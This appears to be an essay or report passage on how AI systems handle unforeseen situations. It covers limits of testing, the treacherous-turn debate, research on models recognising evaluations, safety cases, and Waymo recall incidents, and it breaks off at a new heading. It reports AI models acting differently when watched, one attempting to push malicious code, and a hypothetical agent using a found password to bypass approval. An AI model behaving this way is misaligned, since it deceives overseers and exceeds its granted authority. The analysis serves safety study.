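Novel situations most threaten the assumption of local generalization, which is that similar cases carry similar risks. Plaut gives the example that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, a system that compared spots only by size would treat two very different cases as alike. A richer description of the spots could separate them, but the system would need some way to tell that the difference mattered. The antibiotic order during the shortage looked much like any other month's order, except that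 the wholesaler had little stock left.

Sarah Liaw and Plaut later proved a related result for an agent with no mentor, which can either act or use a fallback that is always safe but earns nothing. The agent always uses the fallback in situations beyond a certain distance from those it knows. Within that distance, it acts unless it has enough evidence that acting there does more harm than good. The longer the agent will operate, the larger the distance can be. The proof assumes that rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become stranger, and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not cover a world that keeps changing.

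### Where caution runs into trouble

Sometimes no fallback is safe. A robot can usually stop making coffee, but if an agent does nothing when a hospital has four days' stock of an antibiotic, the hospital's own patients may go without it. A better response would be a small, reversible step, such as reserving two days' supply while asking the chief pharmacist about the rest. The agent can find such a step only if it understands which of its actions people could undo.

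Help can also come too slowly, because new situations tend to affect many systems at once. The average number of requests per day is therefore a poor guide to how many helpers a company needs. Suppose 1,000 hospital agents ask a shared help desk about the same shortage, and each request takes three minutes. One person would need 50 hours to answer them all, and the wholesaler might sell out within an hour. Requests for confirmation from Waymo's robotaxis piled up similarly during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

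The person the system asks for help may also know no more than it does. The chief pharmacist had never considered what the hospital owed neighboring hospitals, and might have approved the purchase without thinking about them. The pharmacist could at least telephone them, but would only know to do so if the agent mentioned that the order would empty the wholesaler's shelves. If the agent just asked, "May I order more antibiotic?", the pharmacist would probably say yes.

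Asking people more questions does not always make a system safer, because they stop reading them. When new situations are rare, most alarms are false, as with the screening model used on the general public. If one task in 10,000 is new, and a detector catches 99% of new tasks but also flags 1% of ordinary ones, about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Hospitals already have this problem. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

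A system should ask more often when a mistake would cost more. If a question takes $5 of a pharmacist's time and reliably prevents a $50 mistake, it is worth asking when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. For a $10,000 mistake, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. It takes many thousands of comparable cases to check whether a system's confidence is accurate at that level, and a new situation has none. When a mistake would be very costly, it is therefore safer to require approval however confident the system is.

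Plaut argues that companies should not deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway. A company that pays for each question an agent asks has a reason to raise the threshold for asking, especially after a year in which people told the agent to go ahead nearly every time.

Confident errors are the hardest to guard against because a system that is confident in its answer won't ask for help. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost its ring of stones. Rules that require approval for certain actions, however confident the system is, can help, but they also have gaps. The hospital required approval for orders above $20,000, but the antibiotic order cost less than that.

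Another safeguard is to check some decisions at random, even when nothing seems wrong. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does this, and asking at random intervals was one of the two best methods in CoinRun. Random checks work best on errors that a system repeats. If a pharmacist reviewed one order in a hundred, she would probably soon discover that the agent was ordering blood thinners by past use. But she would have a 99% chance of missing a single purchase that emptied the region's supply.

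## What testing can show about situations nobody foresaw

Before anyone relies on a system, its developer can run it through many cases and count the failures. If there are none, that is good evidence that the system won't fail often in similar cases. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, and it may be no evidence at all about how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### The rule of three

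Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of every other use. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians exclude any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

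p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but if people use the system a million times a day, the results still allow for 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three million clean tests, and someone has to judge each result correctly. Testing is much better at ruling out common failures, such as those caused by a wrong goal that shows up in one in a hundred ordinary tasks.

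Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

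Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate does not help much. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli analyzed, the first few fixes cut failures from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models trained on much the same text may also make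 the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

The numbers are also discouraging for cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a driverless car would need to go about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is 5% safer would take about 150 billion miles, because telling the two rates apart would require some 1,500 fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) puts the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years to drive. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with an earlier version may not count as evidence about the current one.

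### When use does not resemble the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose a share q of uses are unlike anything in the tests. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × failure rate in familiar situations + q × failure rate in new ones

Testing in familiar situations can put an upper limit on the failure rate only in those situations. If one use in 10,000 involves a new situation and the system always fails there, a million uses a day will bring 100 failures a day, and no number of tests in familiar situations will reveal the problem. Even a random sample of 3,000 uses has a 74% chance of missing a situation that comes up once in 10,000 uses.

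Developers can collect more varied cases, but a dataset is always finite, while a real physical environment usually has an unbounded set of possible events (Kroll and Berzins, 2022, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

### The safety test objection and the reply

This limit of testing is central to a dispute about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more capable than people might drive humanity extinct. It could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, it could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources that people need. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the legal scholar John Danaher set out an obvious answer, which he called the "safety test objection". It accepts that such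 an AI is possible but holds that careful testing would catch it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can test an AI repeatedly in a closed environment that closely resembles the real world.
2. They will release it only if it behaves well throughout the tests.
3. An AI that behaves well in many realistic tests will very probably behave well after release.
4. Therefore, an AI that developers release will very probably be safe.

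Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the third premise. He argues that drawing balls from one barrel supports a statistical guarantee about the rest of that barrel, but not about a different barrel. An AI in the world, he says, differs from the same AI under test in ways that affect its behavior. It has more options, it may have become more capable, and people may no longer be able to correct it. Good behavior in tests therefore provides no statistical guarantee of good behavior in the world, and any remaining confidence must come from reasons to think the two settings are alike. Yudkowsky uses the term "context change problem" for cases where good behavior does not carry over.

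He accepts that draws from a similar barrel are some evidence, and that pointing to a difference isn't enough, since tomorrow differs from today and nobody expects electrons to change their mass. The reply depends on specific reasons to expect trouble, and two of his reasons describe very different systems.

A system may simply gain new options, as the clinic's scheduling system did once it could reassign every staff hour. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose objective is to produce smiles makes people happy until it can manufacture microscopic smiling faces, which score higher. Neither system needs to hide anything or even have a concept of a test.

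A system may instead behave well because people are watching. Bostrom called this danger a "treacherous turn". An AI that has a harmful goal and understands its position would cooperate during testing, because cooperating gets it released. Yudkowsky compares it to a stranger who promises to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether he is honest, because a con man would hand them over too.

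Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, a clean test result favors one hypothesis over another only if that result was more likely under the first. Suppose a developer is initially 90% sure that a system is sound. She assigns a 9% probability to a flaw that would show up in one test out of a hundred, and 1% to a flaw that would show up in none.

| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 500 clean tests |
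|---|---|---|
| The system is sound | 90% | 98.8% |
| A flaw that shows up in 1% of tests | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| A flaw that shows up in none of the tests | 1% | 1.1% |

The tests have nearly ruled out the ordinary flaw, but a million more like them would not change the bottom row. That row covers both a system that has not yet met a harmful option and one that is pretending. A tester who happens to include the right situation will expose the first, but to expose the second she must also get the system to treat the situation as real.

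In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher worries that if safe and dangerous AIs would both behave well, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and people may already have built a dangerous one without knowing it. Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to a defense of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people cannot grasp. Danaher thinks the parallel could either discredit Bostrom's position or give people a further reason to worry.

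Yudkowsky answers that the con man's motive for seeming honest is easy to understand, unlike a hidden divine purpose for malaria. He adds that evidence can come from sources other than outward behavior, such as records of an AI's reasoning that capture its first intention to conceal something. This seems right. The argument shows that passing tests can't make the bottom row of the table smaller, but estimating how large that row was to begin with requires evidence about actual systems.

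### Models that recognize tests

In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure alone does not show that the model behaved better because it considered this possibility.

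Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use.

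Recognizing a test seems to change some models' behavior more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It fits *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), which reported that suppressing earlier models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

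OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, on long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation improved its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose made its performance worse. For example, a model that treats a blocked command as a test of ingenuity might try to get around the block. So a test can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the purpose the model infers for the test.

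A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Mistaking reality for a test matters in unforeseen situations because they tend to look contrived, as a shortage that empties a whole region's shelves might.

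Developers don't yet know how much models' awareness of being tested distorts their results. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the cybersecurity exercise because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to models' internals so that they can detect awareness a model does not express and test how the model behaves without that awareness.

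### Forecasting rare behavior

Developers can also learn more from each test. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that it refuses once might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. A request can then be informative even if it never gets a harmful answer during the test.

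Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability to expect among n requests, here called p(n), rises in a regular way:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The developer estimates the constants C and k from the ten riskiest test requests and then extends the curve. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that each further tenfold increase in the number of requests will shrink it by a third.

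| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Across the misuse experiments, it underestimated the worst risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. That error rate is still a concern when developers use the forecast to decide whether to release a model.

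The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that changes, for instance when attackers adapt to the model. They suggest that a developer could keep updating the forecast from live use, so that it depends less on old tests. But the method also requires someone to name the harmful behavior in advance, so that a program can look for it. The hospital could have forecast how often its agent would exceed the budget, but it would not have thought to forecast how often the agent would leave another hospital without antibiotics.

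### Stress tests, staged release and operating limits

In a stress test, developers make conditions harder or stranger than usual, or search for inputs that cause failure. This can expose flaws that a random sample would almost never reach, as the attacks on KataGo did. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

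A stress test must also be able to detect the harm. The hospital agent's developer might have simulated a hundred drug shortages, but if the simulation contained only one hospital, buying up the wholesaler's stock would have looked like a success every time. Stress tests therefore depend on the designers having thought of roughly the right kind of trouble and represented everyone it could affect, though the designers don't have to predict the exact event. A simulated wholesaler with limited stock and several customers would have exposed the problem whether the cause was a factory fire, a strike or a flood.

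Staged release tests a system on situations that arise in real use. A company gives the system to a small share of users, watches for failures, and expands access if few occur. If a system will eventually handle a million tasks a day, a month-long trial at 1% of that volume provides 300,000 real cases. If none fail, the rule of three gives an estimated failure rate of at most one in 100,000, or ten failures a day at full scale. The method assumes that early users resemble later ones, that people notice failures, and that they can repair the early ones. It also can't account for events that first occur after the trial, or for harm that arises only when many copies act at once, as when every hospital in a region uses the same ordering agent.

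Developers can set operating limits on where a system may work or what it may do, so that it meets fewer unforeseen situations or can do less damage when it responds to them. Companies confine driverless cars to certain streets and weather, for example, to reduce the number of unforeseen situations the cars meet. Confining a system this way works only if someone can tell when it is near the boundary and it has somewhere safe to stop. It doesn't help with surprises inside the boundary.

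Limits on actions depend less on foresight. If the purchasing software refused to buy more than two weeks' normal use of any drug in a week, the agent could not have bought the wholesaler's whole stock of antibiotic unless that stock was small, whatever had caused the shortage. The cap would have to cover the week's total, because the agent could get around a cap on single orders by placing several. In a severe outbreak the hospital might need more than the cap allows, so someone would have to be available to lift it.

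### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its developer divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For the hospital agent, the main claim might be that its orders will not leave any patient in the region without an essential drug. Test results could support the claim that the agent forecasts normal demand well, and inspecting the purchasing software could support the claim that the agent cannot exceed the weekly cap. A reviewer can then see which conclusions depend on tests and ask whether the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

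Kroll and Berzins described such arguments for AI as "ad hoc" in 2022. The arguments have since become more systematic, at least at some companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to detect. Anthropic bases the latter claim partly on experience with earlier models, which assumes that the new ones are similar enough. The report lists as limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes and that capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

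The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning the company has considered the important ways things could go wrong. Every safety case needs a claim like this, and an unforeseen situation would prove it false. Outside reviewers can test the claim by looking for omissions, and a pharmacist from one of the smaller hospitals would probably have spotted the missing danger quickly. But finding no omissions is a kind of clean test result, and it is only as good as the reviewers' imagination. A developer who doubts that the list of dangers is complete has reason to rest more of the case on restrictions such as the weekly cap, which hold regardless of what the system has learned or why the situation is new.

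## Driverless cars in road conditions their designers did not cover

Driverless cars provide the best public record of how capable AI systems behave in situations their designers did not prepare for. In the United States, companies must report many crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and file a recall report describing any safety defect they find. Most of the recent reports concern Waymo, a sister company of Google whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

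### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which human drivers expect. To prevent false alarms, they had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, which used up most of the remaining time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

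In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Cruise told NHTSA that the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, but dangerous when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

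### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark lights, and its cars treat them as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At some, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer.

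Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it does not show how many the backlog caused.

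Even a small overload can cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 24 arrive. After an hour 240 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 minutes. Waiting cars also hold up traffic, including other robotaxis.

The disruption also affected emergency services. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

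Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, arguing that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". Waymo's designers knew about dark signals and its cars had encountered them before, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars meeting them at once and sharing one pool of helpers. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

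The evidence therefore points to a flaw in the fallback. Each car acted cautiously, but this failed because so many needed help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account fits the timing better than some experts' early suspicion that the cars had lost their cellular connections, since the trouble grew with the number of requests, hours after the first lights went out. But the city has no access to data on how long each stop lasted or where it happened, so lost connections could still have contributed to some of the stops.

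Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Marking an area reduces the helpers' workload by removing some of their checks, which is safe only if the cars judge those intersections correctly on their own. The city also wants better emergency planning. It had some reason to want this before the blackout, because during an emergency in June 2025 its dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

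### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that no one was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

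The car detected the water, but why it continued is unclear because Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank. The car may have been unable to judge the depth, which would be a limit of perception. Or its software may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road, which would be a flaw in the specification. Waymo said the defect occurs on "higher speed roadways", which fits the second explanation slightly better, though a faster car also has less time to assess the water.

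The designers had already considered floods in general. Waymo called its response "additional" restrictions, so it presumably had some already. Outsiders cannot tell how much data from flooded roads the system was trained on, or whether the designers had tested this combination of deep water and fast traffic.

Waymo's first repair was to keep its cars away from flooded roads. On the day of the incident, it changed the cars' maps and tightened its weather limits. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated May 11, noted that the final remedy was still under development. Later that month, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. Such limits depend on people predicting where the water will be,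 and a car that meets an unpredicted flood still behaves as it did before.

### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks are even more ordinary than floods, and highway agencies plan many of them in advance. Yet Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which its cars drove into them. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

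Waymo said the cars put too high a priority on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. The first would be a flaw in the specification. For example, software that gives too much weight to keeping clear of a merging truck may treat an empty lane behind cones as the safest place to go. The second would be a flaw in perception. Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs, which suggests a perception flaw there. For the Bay Area, the "and/or" leaves both explanations possible. A passenger there told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, but either flaw could make a car behave erratically.

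In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed software meant to correct both problems. The software also slowed a car down if it detected that the car might already be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Soon afterwards, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo also paused freeway driving everywhere else. It had offered freeway trips in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US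 freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The June repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. There were 13 known cases in the spring and 11 in the fall, but no one can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. It is also unclear whether the fall closures resembled the spring ones. If they did, the repair did not work well enough. If they did not, it may have worked like the patches to KataGo, which stopped familiar attacks but left the program open to variations.

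Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November because of a problem with closed lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. It filed another recall the same day because cars failed to stay stopped when police directed them with hand signals.

### Stopped school buses

Designers foresee that a car will meet school buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and they write rules for this. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars did stop for such buses, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that an interaction between two parts of the software caused this.

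Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known problems at school buses until Waymo released software, dated August 20, that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and determine that the car should move.

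The bus was nothing new, but the car had a new prediction method, and its designers had not foreseen how the new predictions would affect an old rule. The method exposed a flaw that was mainly in the specification, which did not give the duty to stay stopped priority over the aim of not blocking the bus. Waymo fixed the flaw by correcting the order of priority.

Waymo installed the repair between November 5 and November 17, 2025, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last on November 14, and reported no collisions. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Five came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars might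 not yet have had the new software, but that cannot explain the cases after the December recall, when Austin's count reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on January 12, 2026, and has not determined their cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA states in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March.

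Most of the incidents came after the repair, but that period may also have been much longer than the one before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents from most of that year, the weekly rate could have dropped a long way despite the higher total. School districts were also watching more closely by then. But the later incidents do show that something was still wrong. The repair may have missed some versions of the original defect, or the cars may have had a separate problem with school buses that the first diagnosis did not cover.

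### Recalls as a means of repair

In a traditional recall, the carmaker asks thousands of owners to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can update them all remotely. In the school bus recall, it finished installing new software eight weeks after the first known incident and more than three weeks before it filed the recall report. A correct update improves the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns to wait for a school bus improves only their own driving.

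Waymo's recalls used two kinds of repair, new software and limits on where and when the cars may drive. New software can remove the defect, but only if engineers have diagnosed it correctly, and incidents continued after both the freeway and school bus repairs. Limits on driving work even if nobody knows the cause, which is why Waymo could act within hours of the flood. But they reduce service, so the company will want to lift them as soon as it believes it has a better remedy.

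Updates can also introduce defects, as the new prediction software did after Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles. A developer who changes one component needs to retest situations the system used to handle well.

Developers also cannot fix a problem until someone notices it. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded the violations there, and a bystander's video prompted the first federal investigation. When NHTSA opened that investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened. A mistake on an empty road at night might go unreported for much longer.

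### Crash rates and shared blind spots

Waymo's overall safety record is very good by the available measures. According to its latest published comparison, which Rivers cites, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. In a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

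Waymo took part in all three comparisons, so independent replication would be valuable. But insurance claims come from people outside the company, and Waymo publishes crash data that others can check. Even if the comparison behind the 95% figure had made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are, Waymo's cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes. Deaths are much rarer, so a comparison of fatal crashes needs far more miles.

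A driverless fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still fail every time in one situation. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over 100 million miles. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has one serious crash on ordinary roads. It also encounters 1,000 flooded roads and drives into the water every time, and two of those entries end in serious crashes. The fleet's total is three serious crashes, 85% fewer than the human drivers would have.

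The average also depends on which miles it includes. Kusano and colleagues studied driving from before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so their results are no evidence about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

A crash rate leaves out harm that does not involve a crash. It does not count the ambulance that waited 40 minutes behind a stopped car, or the school buses that cars passed without hitting anyone. In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced the school bus recall and cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers. The cars can have both that safety record and the school bus fault. Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which may be one reason no child was hurt, but a stop arm protects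 children whom a driver cannot yet see.

Every driverless car with the same software has the same flaws, whereas human drivers rarely all share a weakness. In its recall reports involving school buses, floods and freeways, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. In a recall for a faulty batch of brakes, by contrast, only some of the cars might have the defect.

Suppose each of 829 drivers has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a blackout. If their chances are independent, about eight get stuck each time, and other traffic can usually get around them. If the cars are driverless and all run the same software, they might all get through 99 blackouts out of 100 and all get stuck in the other. The average is still about eight per blackout, so averages alone would not distinguish the two cases. But a city can plan for eight stuck cars far more easily than for 829 on the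 same evening, when its fire engines are also busy. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans from driverless car companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

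## AI agents that meet an unexpected obstacle

A driverless car that cannot proceed can usually stop and wait. An AI agent working on a computer has many more options. If a password fails or a file is missing, it can look for another password, rebuild the file, or delete whatever seems to be causing the problem. Much of this is useful, because an agent that gave up at each of the many small obstacles in software work would be little help. It becomes dangerous when an agent with broad permissions meets an obstacle nobody planned for and improvises without checking what its action will affect.

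Suppose a supplier's website rejects the hospital agent's password. The agent searches the hospital's shared folders, finds the chief pharmacist's login in an old document and uses it to place a $30,000 order. The drugs arrive on time, but the order has bypassed the approval rule because the website treats it as the pharmacist's. The hospital never meant to give the agent the pharmacist's authority, but it hadn't told the agent not to use other people's passwords.

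People choose an agent's permissions based on how they expect it to do a task, but those permissions also determine what it can do if it tries another approach. A more capable agent isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

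### The PocketOS deletion

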